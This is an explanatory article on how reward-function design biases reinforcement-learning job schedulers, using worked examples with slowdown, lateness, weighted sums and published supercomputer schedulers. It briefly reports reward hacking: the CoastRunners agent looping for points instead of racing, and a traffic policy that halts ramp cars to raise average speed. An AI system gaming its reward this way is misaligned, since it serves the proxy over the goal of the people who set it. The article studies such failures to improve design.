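# How Reward-Function Design Biases Reinforcement-Learning Policies, with Scheduling as the Example

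## Reward functions, policies and the measures of a good schedule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards whatever produces the highest total. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that an engineer usually writes by hand.

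Job scheduling is the task of deciding which waiting job a machine should run next. On a supercomputer, the jobs are programs that users submit to a shared queue, and in a factory they are customers' orders. Scheduling is a good place to study reward functions because the things people want from a schedule (short waits, punctual delivery, a busy machine) all have standard measures, and these measures often conflict. A reward function can look reasonable and still produce a scheduler that favors short jobs while long ones wait, or one that keeps the machine busy but misses deadlines. A familiar example of a similar problem outside scheduling is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an OpenAI agent circled through three targets for points instead of finishing the race.

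Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, count only four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook on how to design a reward function when no performance metric exists beforehand. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers never have to design one, because they report results on established benchmarks that come with a reward function. Researchers first face the problem when they work on a real application.

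### One decision, from the queue to the reward

*On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents* (Cunha and Chaimowicz, 2021) uses an example small enough to follow by hand. Three jobs arrive together at a machine with two processors. Each job needs one processor, so one has to wait. The jobs will run for two, three and four time steps.

The *state* is the information the program has when it must choose: which processors are busy and for how long, which jobs are waiting, and how long each will run. This information is rarely complete. In DeepRM, the earlier learning scheduler that Cunha and Chaimowicz build on, the state is a picture-like grid that shows the processors some steps into the future and the first few jobs in the queue. Later jobs appear only as marks in a backlog column, and any that don't fit in the column are not shown.

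An *action* is either starting one of the visible jobs or starting none and letting time pass. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state, such as "always start the shortest job". A learned policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action.

In this design, starting a job earns a *reward* of zero. When the clock advances by one step, the reward is minus the sum of 1/(running time) over every job still in the system, waiting or running. While all three jobs are present, that makes −(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or −13/12 per step. Each step in the system subtracts 1/2 for the two-step job and 1/4 for the four-step job, so the designers have already made delay count more for shorter jobs.

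The program learns to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole episode. Here an episode runs from the arrival of the three jobs until the last one finishes. If the policy starts the two-step and three-step jobs immediately and the four-step job when a processor comes free, the return is −3.5. If it starts the four-step and three-step jobs first and makes the two-step job wait, the return is −4.5, so the first order is better by this measure.

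Many designs also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% as much. Cunha and Chaimowicz say the discount allows for uncertainty about future rewards, and it also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. The value of γ is a design decision. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and since starting any of the three jobs earns zero, training would not favour putting the short job first. The rewards for the two orders differ only from the third time step onwards.

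Cunha and Chaimowicz use a family of training methods called policy gradients. The program runs many episodes with its current policy, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network so that choices which led to better-than-expected returns become more probable. This process includes no description of the schedule's purpose, so training does not adjust the policy to account for things that matter to the people who run the machine but make no difference to the return.

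### Five measures and whom they serve

A job has a submission time s, a waiting time w, a running time r, a completion time c and, if someone has promised it by a certain time, a due date d.

**Response time** is how long the user waits for a result, c − s, which equals w + r. In *Metrics for Packing Efficiency and Fairness of HPC Cluster Batch Job Scheduling*, Goponenko, Lamar and colleagues treat its average as a measure of the performance that a user perceives.

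**Slowdown** is (w + r)/r, the response time as a multiple of the running time. A job that starts at once has a slowdown of 1. This measure also reflects the user's interests, assuming people will tolerate a longer wait for a longer job. The reward in the three-job example subtracts 1/r for every step a job spends in the system, so the total penalty for each job equals its slowdown by the time it leaves.

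**Makespan** is the time at which the last job in a set finishes, which is the largest c. **Utilisation** is the processor-time that jobs use, divided by the number of processors times the length of the period. Operators care about both because they have paid for the machine and want it busy. TU Delft's *Measuring NFRs* describes job-level measures such as waiting time versus system-level measures such as utilisation as the traditional trade-off in distributed systems.

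**Lateness** is a job's completion time minus its due date (c − d), so it is negative for a job that finishes early. It reflects the customer's interests. *Scheduling Problems and Solutions* (Schwiegelshohn, 2006) includes an example from a standard textbook of a factory that prints, glues and sews paper bags, where each order has a due time and a penalty for missing it.

The three jobs are enough to show that these measures can conflict. Suppose the two-step and three-step jobs are due at step 6 and the four-step job at step 5, counting from arrival.

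| Measure | Four-step job waits | Two-step job waits |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 3.67 steps | 4 steps |
| Average slowdown | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Makespan | 6 steps | 5 steps |
| Utilisation up to the makespan | 75% | 90% |
| Jobs past their due date | 1 | 0 |
| Average lateness | −2 steps | −1.67 steps |

Both schedules are correct, but a user looking at the averages would choose the first, while the operator and the customer with the four-step job would choose the second.

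Oddly, the last row shows better average lateness for the schedule that misses a deadline. The lecture notes *Due Dates* explain that mean lateness equals mean completion time minus mean due date. The order of the jobs can't change the mean due date, so a scheduler rewarded for low average lateness would learn the same thing as one rewarded for low average completion time. To make due dates matter, the designer has to stop early jobs from offsetting late ones, for instance by using tardiness, which is lateness with negative values set to zero. In the example, total tardiness is one step for the first schedule and zero for the second.

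Makespan and utilisation can also mislead. Feitelson and Rudolph, in *Metrics and Benchmarking for Parallel Job Scheduling*, recommend makespan for a fixed batch of jobs that are all available at the start. They point out that when new jobs keep arriving, utilisation depends largely on how much work users submit and very little on the scheduler. Goponenko and colleagues add that the last completion alone determines both measures, so they may not reflect the timing of any other job.

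The same two papers raise different but valid objections to average response time. Feitelson and Rudolph say it gives too much emphasis to long jobs. For example, a hundred one-hour jobs and a single three-week job average out at six hours. Goponenko and colleagues say it improves when small jobs go first. Long jobs dominate the average, but a scheduler cannot shorten them. It can only reorder the queue, and the easiest way to lower the average is to let many small jobs overtake a big one. Goponenko and colleagues' objection is therefore more useful for predicting what a trained policy will do.

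Slowdown can improve even when users wait longer for results. In *Metrics for Parallel Job Scheduling and their Convergence*, Feitelson compares a job that runs at once on one processor for 100 seconds with a job that waits 90 seconds and then runs on ten processors for 10 seconds. Both jobs finish after 100 seconds and use the same amount of processor time, but the slowdown is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. A scheduler that also chooses how many processors a job gets can therefore lower its slowdown by assigning fewer processors and letting it run longer.

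### Objective, metric and reward

"Objective", "metric" and "reward" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The *true objective* is what the designers or users want from the schedule, even if nobody has written it down. For a supercomputer, Goponenko and colleagues list valuable output without wasted capacity, fairness between users, and good service to each individual. A *metric* is a number calculated from finished schedules to compare schedulers. The *reward* is the number the learning program receives during training. A reward function that stands in for the true objective is a *proxy reward*, as nearly all hand-written reward functions are.

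The metric chosen to represent an objective can determine which scheduler looks better. Feitelson simulated a million jobs under two versions of backfilling, the common practice of letting a later job fill a gap in the schedule. EASY backfilling allows this if it does not delay the first job in the queue; the conservative version allows it only if it delays no job that already has a place in the schedule. EASY had a lower average response time, about 16,900 seconds against 18,300, but the conservative version did better on slowdown and its variants. A researcher who had picked one metric in advance would have reported a clear winner. Knox and colleagues looked for research on measuring how well such a metric matches the interests of the people affected, and found none. They say that in practice designers judge this by looking at trained policies and reflecting on what went wrong.

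Turning a metric into a reward can be trivial. In *RLScheduler* (2019), a learning scheduler for supercomputers, the user chooses a goal, such as high utilisation or low average bounded slowdown. The reward is then either the utilisation itself or the negative of the average bounded slowdown. Bounded slowdown is slowdown calculated with very short running times raised to a minimum, usually 10 seconds.

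*A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* (2024) also aims at low bounded slowdown, but its reward is the fractional improvement over a conventional scheduler on the same sequence of jobs. This reward can rank policies differently from average slowdown. For example, the conventional scheduler might score 4 on a quiet sequence and 400 on a congested one. If policy A lowers only the quiet score, to 2, and policy B lowers only the congested score, to 300, then A earns the higher average reward (0.25 against 0.125), but B has the lower average slowdown (152 against 201). There may be good reasons to prefer fractional improvement, since a few congested sequences would otherwise dominate the average reward, but maximizing it is not the same as minimizing average slowdown.

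The same reward function contains a second term. Backfilling must not delay the job that is next in line, but the program cannot know when it chooses a job whether a delay will follow, so the designers replaced the rule with a large penalty, subtracted whenever a delay occurs. The improvement term can never exceed 1, so a penalty well above that outweighs any gain from a choice that is certain to cause a delay. However, the program mostly faces delays that are possible rather than certain, and the size of the penalty then determines how much risk the trained policy takes.

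### A wrong reward or a failure to learn

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward function and the true objective, so that the policy that earns the most reward is not the one people wanted. A scheduler can also behave badly because training fails to find the wanted policy, even though the reward function ranks it highest. Cunha and Chaimowicz report that schedulers of the DeepRM type can get stuck in local minima, where every small change to the policy lowers the return although a much better policy exists.

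Inadequate training and a badly designed reward can both produce a schedule that somebody dislikes, but comparing returns helps to tell them apart. Designers can take a schedule they prefer, perhaps from a simple hand-written rule, and calculate what it would have earned under the training reward. Suppose the operator of the two-processor machine wants low slowdown, and the trained policy makes the two-step job wait. The policy's return is −4.5 and the preferred schedule would have earned −3.5, so the training is at fault, and longer training or a better algorithm may help. Now suppose the operator wants the machine free by step 5, and the trained policy makes the four-step job wait. The policy's return is −3.5, the best available, and the preferred schedule would have earned less. The training has worked, and more of it would only make the policy produce the unwanted schedule more reliably.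 In this sense, Knox and colleagues hold that a perfect optimiser is no better than the metric it optimises.

The test is limited because it needs a preferred schedule to compare against, and because a system can have both faults at once. Roy notes that a poorly specified reward function may lead to unwanted behaviour, slow learning, or both. The scheduling rewards above show how a designer might avoid one fault but run into the other. *RLScheduler* and the backfilling system can calculate average bounded slowdown only after they have scheduled the whole sequence of jobs, so every action before the last earns zero. This reward stays close to the metric, but the learning algorithm has to work out from a single number at the end which of many choices helped.

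## How weights decide which objective wins: a five-job example

A reward based on a single metric leaves out every other objective, and people who run a machine usually care about at least two. Because the return is a single number, a designer who adds a second objective has to decide how much it is worth relative to the first. Designers commonly use a *weighted sum*, multiplying each objective by a fixed number, its weight, and adding the results.

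*Reinforcement Learning based Workflow Scheduling in Cloud and Edge Computing Environments* (2024), a review of learning schedulers for multi-step computing tasks, calls the weighted sum a popular technique but warns that choosing weights takes expertise, that even experts may not pick the best ones, and that trying many combinations takes a lot of resources. In factory scheduling, *Towards Standardising Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Production Scheduling Problems* (2021) found that 18 of 37 publications aimed to minimize makespan. For work with several objectives, it cites four examples that combine them into one score and only one that looks for a range of trade-offs.

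Two published schedulers use weighted sums like these as rewards. *Graph-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Unrelated Parallel Machine Scheduling* (Soykan, Mondesire and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory scheduler meant to meet due dates and limit the time spent setting up machines between jobs. One reward tested in the paper penalizes each decision by α times the tardiness it adds, weighted by job importance, plus β times the setup time. The paper reports that α and β strongly affect the trade-off the policy learns and need careful tuning. For the supercomputer Theta, the reward in *Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC* (Fan, Lan and colleagues, 2021) adds three terms, which favor starting jobs that have waited long, starting large jobs and keeping processors busy. Each term has a weight of one third, which administrators can change.

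### Five jobs on one machine

A machine runs one job at a time and never interrupts a job. At hour 0, five jobs are waiting. Four take one hour each and have no due dates. The fifth takes ten hours and is due at hour 12. The work takes 14 hours in any order, so makespan and utilisation are always the same. The order does affect slowdown, which matters to all five users, and lateness, which matters to the owner of the long job.

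The short jobs are interchangeable, so the only decision is how many to run before the long one. If all four run first, the jobs finish at hours 1, 2, 3, 4 and 14. A one-hour job's slowdown equals the hour it finishes, and the long job's is 14/10 = 1.4, so the mean slowdown is 2.28. The long job is two hours late. If only two short jobs run first, the long job finishes exactly on time, but the other two short jobs finish at hours 13 and 14 and the mean slowdown rises to 6.24.

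Suppose the scheduler receives one reward at the end of the episode:

reward = −(mean slowdown) − w × (hours late)

Finishing early earns nothing. The weight on lateness is w, and the last three columns of the table give the reward for three values of w.

| Short jobs before the long one | Long job finishes | Mean slowdown | Hours late | w = 1 | w = 1.98 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | hour 14 | 2.28 | 2 | −4.28 | −6.24 | −8.28 |
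| 3 | hour 13 | 4.26 | 1 | −5.26 | −6.24 | −7.26 |
| 2 | hour 12 | 6.24 | 0 | −6.24 | −6.24 | −6.24 |
| 1 | hour 11 | 8.22 | 0 | −8.22 | −8.22 | −8.22 |
| 0 | hour 10 | 10.2 | 0 | −10.2 | −10.2 | −10.2 |

Running all the short jobs first earns the highest reward when w is below 1.98, and the on-time schedule earns it when w is above 1.98. The schedule that is one hour late is never the sole winner, although an operator might consider it a sensible compromise. At exactly 1.98, it ties with its two neighbours. In some other problems, no weights can select a particular trade-off.

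As w increases, the best schedule therefore changes only once, at w = 2, when the long job moves forward two places. An engineer who raises w from 0.5 to 1 and then to 1.5 will see no change in the best schedule and might reasonably conclude that the lateness term has no effect. *Job Scheduling in Datacenters using Constraint Controlled RL* (2022) describes each set of penalty coefficients as having its own optimal solution, but in this example all the weights share just two optimal schedules. With more jobs of more varied lengths, there would be more thresholds, and the schedule would change less at each one.

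Thresholds may help explain why wrong weights sometimes do no harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the term *misweighting* for a reward that contains the right objectives but gets their relative importance wrong. Its experiments included four such rewards, two for simulated traffic, one for a simulated epidemic and one for a video game. According to the paper's summary, only one, which penalised lane changes too lightly, made the true objective worse. The other three errors may have been too small to change which behaviour scored best, but the experiments can't confirm this because they varied the capability of the trained program, not the size of the error.

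Even with a weight on the right side of the threshold, training may not find the schedule that the weight favours. *GDPO* (2026), which presents a method for training on several rewards at once, reports that changing the weights does not always have the intended effect when one objective is much easier to achieve than another. Giving the easier reward only when the program also meets the harder objective worked better than increasing the harder objective's weight.

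### Where the threshold comes from

The value 1.98 follows from a single swap. Take a long job of P hours that runs immediately after a one-hour job, and exchange the two. The short job now finishes P hours later, which adds P to its slowdown. The long job finishes one hour earlier, which takes 1/P off its slowdown. No other job moves. With n jobs in total, the mean slowdown rises by

(P − 1/P)/n

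While the long job is still late, the swap also removes one hour of lateness, worth w. The swap improves the objective if w is larger than the rise in mean slowdown. With P = 10 and n = 5, the threshold is (10 − 0.1)/5 = 1.98. Each swap raises mean slowdown by the same amount, so the first three schedules in the table tie at that weight.

The threshold depends on the length of the long job, so a weight that works on one workload can fail on another. Suppose an engineer chooses w = 3 because it gets the ten-hour job done on time. Later the long job takes 20 hours and is due at hour 22, which again leaves room for two short jobs before it. The threshold is now (20 − 0.05)/5 = 3.99. Running the short jobs first gives a mean slowdown of 2.24 and a reward of −8.24, while the on-time schedule gives a mean slowdown of 10.22 and a reward of −10.22. The policy with the highest reward now finishes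 the long job two hours late, even though the reward function and the engineer's goals haven't changed.

Whether delivering late is an error depends on why the weight was set to 3. If the operator would accept at most three extra points of mean slowdown to avoid an hour of lateness, then delivering late is correct, because avoiding each hour now adds almost four points. But if the engineer chose 3 because it produced punctual schedules, the weight was never based on how much slowdown the operator would accept.

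The threshold also depends on the number of jobs, because the reward averages slowdown over all the jobs but does not average lateness. With nine short jobs in the queue instead of four, the threshold falls to 0.99. At a weight of 1.5, the ten-hour job would finish on time in the longer queue but late in the shorter one. If the hours late were also divided by the number of jobs, the threshold would be 9.9 for any n.

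A very large weight does no harm in the original example, because once the long job is on time, the slowdown term still decides between the remaining orders. But suppose the ten-hour job is due at hour 9, which no schedule can meet. Any weight above 1.98 now puts that job first, so it finishes one hour late instead of five. All four short jobs then wait ten hours or more, and the mean slowdown is 10.2. An operator might not want to delay the short jobs that long for a deadline that would be missed anyway.

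Uncertainty about the deadline is still a reason to set the weight well above the threshold, as it was for the backfilling scheduler's delay penalty. Suppose the customer might accept the long job at hour 14, and let p be the probability that the original deadline stands. Running the short jobs first then has an expected penalty of 2.28 + 2wp, compared with a certain 6.24 for the on-time schedule, so it is the better choice when p is below 1.98/w. At w = 3, the best policy runs the short jobs first at up to a 66% risk of finishing the long job two hours late. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a weight of 198.

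Knox and colleagues call this kind of break-even probability an *indifference point* and recommend comparing it with the risk people would tolerate. For nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, they calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked scored higher than driving it. Seven scored a trip certain to end in a crash above staying parked. Even the one with the lowest break-even crash rate would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The weights on progress and collisions may have looked reasonable in isolation, but a calculation like this is needed to see their combined effect.

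### Leaving an objective out

Leaving lateness out of the reward is the same as setting w to zero. The best policy then runs the four short jobs first whether the long job is due at hour 12, hour 10 or not at all. Knox and colleagues describe leaving out an attribute as indifference to it. This indifference causes harm only when the objectives conflict. If the long job were due at hour 14, the scheduler would meet the deadline without being rewarded for it.

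*SLAB* (2026) found both outcomes in one system, a scheduler for factories that make prefabricated building modules. The scheduler's reward covers only makespan, yet on orders of 30 modules or more, the learned policy had the lowest tardiness of the methods compared. On orders of 10 and 20 modules, a simple rule that always takes the shortest task produced less tardiness. Testing only on large orders would have suggested that a makespan reward was enough. *SLAB* concludes that a factory scheduling small orders against due dates would need a tardiness term in the reward.

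If the reward instead drops slowdown and counts only hours late, the last three schedules in the table all earn zero, although their mean slowdowns range from 6.24 to 10.2. The reward doesn't distinguish among them, so which one users get may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

### Hours, minutes and scale

Slowdown is a ratio and has no unit, but lateness does. If the software measures lateness in minutes, the threshold becomes 1.98/60, or 0.033. A weight of 1 then produces an on-time schedule, whereas in hours the same weight makes the long job two hours late. Conversely, a weight of 0.05 per minute equals 3 per hour and gets the job done on time, but if the job records switch to hours and the weight stays at 0.05, lateness has almost no effect on the reward.

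Because of this, the size of a published weight is a poor guide to priorities. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) trains programs that assign jobs to servers and gives queue length a weight of 1 and energy a weight of 20. The queue penalty typically runs from 0 to 20 while the energy ratio stays below 1, so the weights bring the two to a similar size and do not make energy twenty times as important. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Multi-Objective Scheduling With Varying Queue Sizes* (2020) lists differing scales among the inherent difficulties of combining several objectives into one reward, and avoids the problem by dividing the task among separate learning programs.

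Another common remedy is to rescale every objective before weighting it. *A Knowledge Distillation-empowered Adaptive Federated Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2025) subtracts the lowest achievable completion time from the actual one, divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest times, and does the same for energy. Both terms then range from 0 to 1, and a single weight sets the balance between them.

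Dividing each term by its range removes the units, but the designer is still setting an exchange rate, just less visibly. In the five-job example, mean slowdown runs from 2.28 to 10.2, a range of 7.92, and lateness runs from 0 to 2 hours. Equal weights on the rescaled terms make an hour of lateness worth 7.92/2, or 3.96 points of mean slowdown, and the on-time schedule wins. Rescaling also works for the 20-hour job, because the range of slowdowns grows along with the threshold. But the exchange rate now depends on the due date. If the ten-hour job were due at hour 10, lateness would run from 0 to 4 hours, an hour of it would be worth only 1.98 points, and all five schedules would tie. The tighter deadline would make each late hour count for less, which is probably not what the customer wants.

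The trade-off between the terms in Fan and colleagues' reward similarly depends on the queue, even though each weight stays at one third. Their waiting term divides a job's wait by the longest wait in the queue, and their size term divides the job's node count by the machine's 4,360 nodes. Between these two terms, an extra hour of waiting counts as much as 436 extra nodes when the longest wait is 10 hours, but only about 44 when it is 100 hours.

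The scale can also depend on what else is in an experiment. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026) combines energy and tardiness into a score to choose the scheduling algorithm that its learning system uses. The weight on energy is the mean tardiness over all the experiments divided by twice the mean energy, so tardiness counts for about twice as much on average. Adding an algorithm with high tardiness and ordinary energy use to the comparison therefore raises the weight on energy for all the others.

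### Four short jobs and one long one

Even with w at zero, the mean slowdown counts a short job's delay more heavily than a long job's. Moving the long job ahead of a short one adds 10 to the short job's slowdown and takes only 0.1 off the long job's. This bias comes partly from dividing by running time, as in the three-job example, and partly from the number of short jobs, which account for four of the five terms in the average.

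A different average separates the two effects. It first averages the slowdowns of the four short jobs, then averages the result with the long job's slowdown, so that each kind of job counts for half. Running the short jobs first still gives the lower average, but the threshold drops from 1.98 to 1.2. With a weight of 1.5, the long job is late under the ordinary average and on time under the grouped one. If all four short jobs belong to one user, the ordinary average in effect counts that user four times. It could also reward someone for splitting a ten-hour job into ten one-hour jobs.

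Averages of other quantities behave the same way. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, a learned policy controlled cars joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. The policy learned to stop its cars on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered them and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the people on the ramp were stuck there.

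With only five jobs, the harm is limited to two hours. If new one-hour jobs kept arriving fast enough to keep the machine busy, a scheduler that always ran short jobs first would never start the long one. *Minimizing ℓ₂ Norm of Flow Time by Starvation Mitigation* (2021) describes this as a known weakness of always running the job with the least work remaining, the rule that gives the lowest average response time. First come, first served keeps the longest response time as low as possible, but can make the average much worse.

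The same pattern appears when jobs need different numbers of processors. In *MARS*, Kurkure, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a look-ahead scheduler for low average waiting time and replayed a year of jobs from each of two supercomputers. Small and medium jobs, which made up most of the workload, waited far less on average than under the production scheduler's rule, but the largest jobs mostly fared worse.

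## Supercomputer schedulers rewarded for average slowdown

Average bounded slowdown is one of the most widely used metrics in supercomputer scheduling research, and several learning schedulers use it as their entire reward. A designer who uses a single metric has no weights to choose, but this metric itself gives some jobs far more weight than others.

For a job that waits w seconds and runs for r seconds, bounded slowdown is

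max(1, (w + r) / max(r, 10))

The floor of 10 seconds limits the slowdown of extremely short jobs. A program that waits an hour and crashes after running for one second has an ordinary slowdown of 3,601, and the floor cuts this to about 360. The outer maximum keeps a job that finishes within ten seconds of being submitted from scoring below 1.

The ten-second floor doesn't affect longer jobs. An extra hour of waiting adds 360 to the bounded slowdown of a ten-second job, 1 to that of a one-hour job and 0.1 to that of a ten-hour job. A scheduler that minimises the average would therefore delay a ten-hour job by up to 3,600 hours, or 150 days, to save a ten-second job one hour. The formula doesn't include the number of processors, so a ten-hour job on a thousand nodes counts the same as a ten-hour job on one.

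Goponenko and colleagues call the floor "a crude patch" and show how unevenly computation can be distributed across jobs in a real workload. They use a two-year log from SDSC-SP2, a 128-processor machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and measure each job by its *area*, the number of processors multiplied by the running time. The smallest 80% of jobs account for less than 5% of the computation, and the largest 5% account for more than half. Those small jobs make up 80% of the terms in an average over jobs, even before the division by running time gives short jobs more weight.

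### RLScheduler

*RLScheduler* trains in a simulator that replays job logs. Its state covers up to 128 waiting jobs, keeping the oldest if there are more. For each job, the state includes the submission time, the requested processors and running time, and the processors currently free. It excludes the actual running time, which would also be unavailable on a real machine.

A small neural network with fewer than 1,000 parameters scores one waiting job at a time, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. During training, the scheduler picks a job at random using these probabilities. After training, it always picks the most probable job. Because the network scores each job separately, a job's score doesn't depend on its place in the list or on the other waiting jobs. The trained policy is therefore a priority rule like "shortest job first", except that its formula is learned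 in training rather than written by an expert.

Each training episode schedules 256 consecutive jobs and ends with a single reward, the negative of their average bounded slowdown. A second network learns to predict this reward for each sequence, and training uses the difference between the actual and predicted rewards, so the policy isn't penalized just because a sequence is congested.

The metric made training difficult on one log, from the PIK-IPLEX cluster. Under shortest-job-first scheduling, the average slowdown was close to 1 for most job sequences but reached about 80,000 in a short congested period. The program learned almost nothing from the easy sequences, and the rare hard ones dominated training, which had not settled after 100 rounds. The researchers fixed this by training first on sequences of moderate difficulty, whose slowdown under shortest job first was between the median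 and twice the mean, and adding the rest later. They note that utilisation varies much less between sequences and that training on it benefits little from this approach.

The trained policies did well on the metric. On SDSC-SP2 with backfilling, the trained policy's average bounded slowdown was 398, compared with 548 for the best of five fixed rules and 1,595 for first come, first served. Across four logs, each tested with and without backfilling, the trained policies came first in five of eight comparisons.

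Long jobs have little effect on an average slowdown of 398. Each test used 1,024 jobs, which on SDSC-SP2 arrive over about 12 days. A job can reach a slowdown of 398 within two weeks only if it runs for less than 51 minutes, whereas a ten-hour job that waits the full two weeks has a slowdown of only about 35. The difference between 548 and 398 therefore comes mostly from how soon short jobs start.

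*RLScheduler* also trained separate policies for utilisation, and those tests show that a rule can do well on slowdown but badly on utilisation. One such rule is F1, a formula that other researchers fitted to simulations to reduce bounded slowdown. On the artificial workload Lublin-2, without backfilling, F1 had the lowest slowdown of all the schedulers but the second-lowest utilisation, at 48% compared with 56% for shortest job first.

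On another artificial workload, Lublin-1, F1 reached 82% utilisation without backfilling, while the policy trained for utilisation reached 71%. Because F1 did better on the same measure the policy was rewarded for, the shortfall was a failure of training rather than a fault in the reward. *RLScheduler* scores each policy only on the metric it was trained on, so the published results don't show how the slowdown policies affected utilisation or the largest jobs.

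One variant averages bounded slowdown for each user and sets the reward to minus the worst of these averages. This prevents a user with many jobs from dominating the reward, which matters on a log like HPC2N, where one user submitted about 40,000 jobs and the average user about 700. But short jobs still dominate each user's average, and the user with the worst average is likely to be one who submits short jobs. On SDSC-SP2 with backfilling, the worst average was 2,712 under the learned policy, compared with 3,840 under the best fixed rule.

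### SchedInspector

*SchedInspector* (Zhang, Dai and Xie, 2022) keeps an existing scheduler and trains a second program, the inspector, to check its choices. When the scheduler selects a job, the inspector either accepts the choice or returns the job to the queue until the next scheduling point.

Rejecting a job can help when a job better suited to the free nodes is about to arrive. In an example from a talk by Zhang and colleagues, ten nodes are free and the scheduler selects a job that needs twelve. It would normally hold the ten nodes until two more come free. If the inspector rejects the job and one that needs ten nodes arrives, the new job can start immediately. If nothing suitable arrives, the rejection may waste time while nodes sit idle.

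The reward is the percentage by which the inspector lowers average bounded slowdown compared with the base scheduler alone. The backfilling system described earlier uses the same kind of relative reward. In seminar slides, Yihe Wang prefers it to the plain difference in slowdown, because congested sequences would dominate that measure, and to a reward that only counts wins and losses, because that treats a tiny improvement the same as a huge one.

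Zhang and colleagues report improvements of up to 69% in average bounded slowdown and up to 52% in average waiting time, with an effect on utilisation that is typically below 1%. The small effect on utilisation is good evidence that the rejections waste little of the machine's capacity overall, but much weaker evidence that large jobs were unharmed, because very different schedules can have nearly the same utilisation. In *RLScheduler*'s tests on HPC2N without backfilling, F1 and a rule called UNICEP had utilisations of 63.7% and 63.6%, but average bounded slowdowns of 118 and 610.

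Zhang and colleagues also looked at the highest bounded slowdown of any job in a sequence, which Wang's slides describe as a way to avoid starving long jobs. This metric gives long jobs only limited protection. A ten-hour job that waits ten days has a slowdown of 25, while a ten-second job that waits five minutes has a slowdown of 31. In a sequence of these two jobs, the maximum would be 31 and would not reflect the ten-day wait.

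### Weighting jobs by the computation they contain

Goponenko and colleagues recommend a little-known metric, *area-weighted response time*, for detecting this kind of harm. They derive it from a simple model in which a job's results start producing value when the job completes, at time c, at a rate proportional to its area, a. Each hour of delay therefore loses value in proportion to a, and the best schedule minimises the sum of a × c over all jobs.

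The completion time is the submission time s plus the response time, and the scheduler can't change when users submit. Minimising the sum of a × c is therefore the same as minimising the sum of a × (c − s). Dividing by the total area gives an average in hours:

area-weighted response time = Σ a(c − s) / Σ a

Weighting each job by its length removes the size bias. Suppose a job of length P runs immediately before a job of length Q on one machine, and the scheduler swaps them. The job of length P finishes Q hours later, which adds PQ to the weighted sum. The job of length Q finishes P hours earlier, which subtracts PQ, so the sum stays the same.

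In the five-job example, running the short jobs first gives (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 10 × 14)/14, and running the long job first gives (10 × 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14)/14. Both equal 150/14, or 10.71 hours, and so does every other order.

Area-weighted response time does change when a schedule moves computation earlier. In the example with three jobs and two processors, it is 37/9, or 4.11 steps, if the four-step job waits and 35/9, or 3.89, if the two-step job waits. Average response time and average slowdown both favoured the first schedule. Area-weighted response time favours the second, as makespan and utilisation did, because the second schedule leaves less of the machine idle while work remains. Splitting a job doesn't affect the metric as long as the pieces occupy the same processors at the same times, so users gain nothing by breaking up their work.

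Used alone as a reward, though, the metric would be useless for the five jobs. All the schedules earn the same reward, and the metric ignores due dates, so the long job could finish on time or two hours late. Adding a lateness penalty with any positive weight would rank the on-time schedules above the others but, like a reward for punctuality alone, would not distinguish among the on-time schedules.

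The model behind the metric is also debatable. Goponenko and colleagues assume that all projects are equally important and all programs similarly efficient. If efficiency varies, a wasteful program counts for more than an efficient one that produces the same result. A one-minute test run counts for almost nothing, even if its owner can't continue working until it finishes. The researchers allow extra priority weights for more important projects, but somebody has to choose those weights.

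### Six supercomputer logs

Goponenko and colleagues used the metric to test fixed scheduling rules, not learned policies, on logs from six machines. Their baseline is a form of backfilling that takes jobs in order of arrival and reserves processors for each one, so no later job can delay an earlier one. They compared it with a rule that sorts the queue by area, smallest first. The table gives the change from the baseline when the scheduler knows exact running times. Lower is better in the last three columns.

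| Log | Utilisation in the log | Average bounded slowdown | Average response time | Area-weighted response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC-SP2 | 85% | −83% | −33% | +632% |
| SDSC-SP2 | 83% | −77% | +72% | +995% |
| SDSC-BLUE | 77% | −88% | −38% | +269% |
| KTH-SP2 | 70% | −69% | −17% | +68% |
| Blue Waters | 68% | −92% | −47% | +17% |
| CEA-Curie | 62% | −84% | −21% | +20% |

Smallest-area-first greatly improves bounded slowdown on every machine. On SDSC-SP2, however, it raises area-weighted response time to almost eleven times the baseline. The rule re-sorts the queue at each scheduling round, so new small jobs keep moving ahead of large ones already waiting. Even the ordinary average response time gets worse on SDSC-SP2, although that metric also favours small jobs.

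On Blue Waters, the rule achieves the biggest reduction in slowdown and raises area-weighted response time by only 17%. The harm depends on the workload and is broadly greater on busier machines. The three logs with the highest utilisation have the three largest increases in response time. A likely reason is that less busy machines have quiet periods in which delayed large jobs can catch up. Six logs are too few to be sure, since they also differ in machine size, period and mix of jobs.

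If load is the cause, a scheduler might need different objectives at different times. A doctoral thesis by Lingfei Wang at the University of Melbourne includes a controller that adjusts the scheduling objectives to current system conditions.

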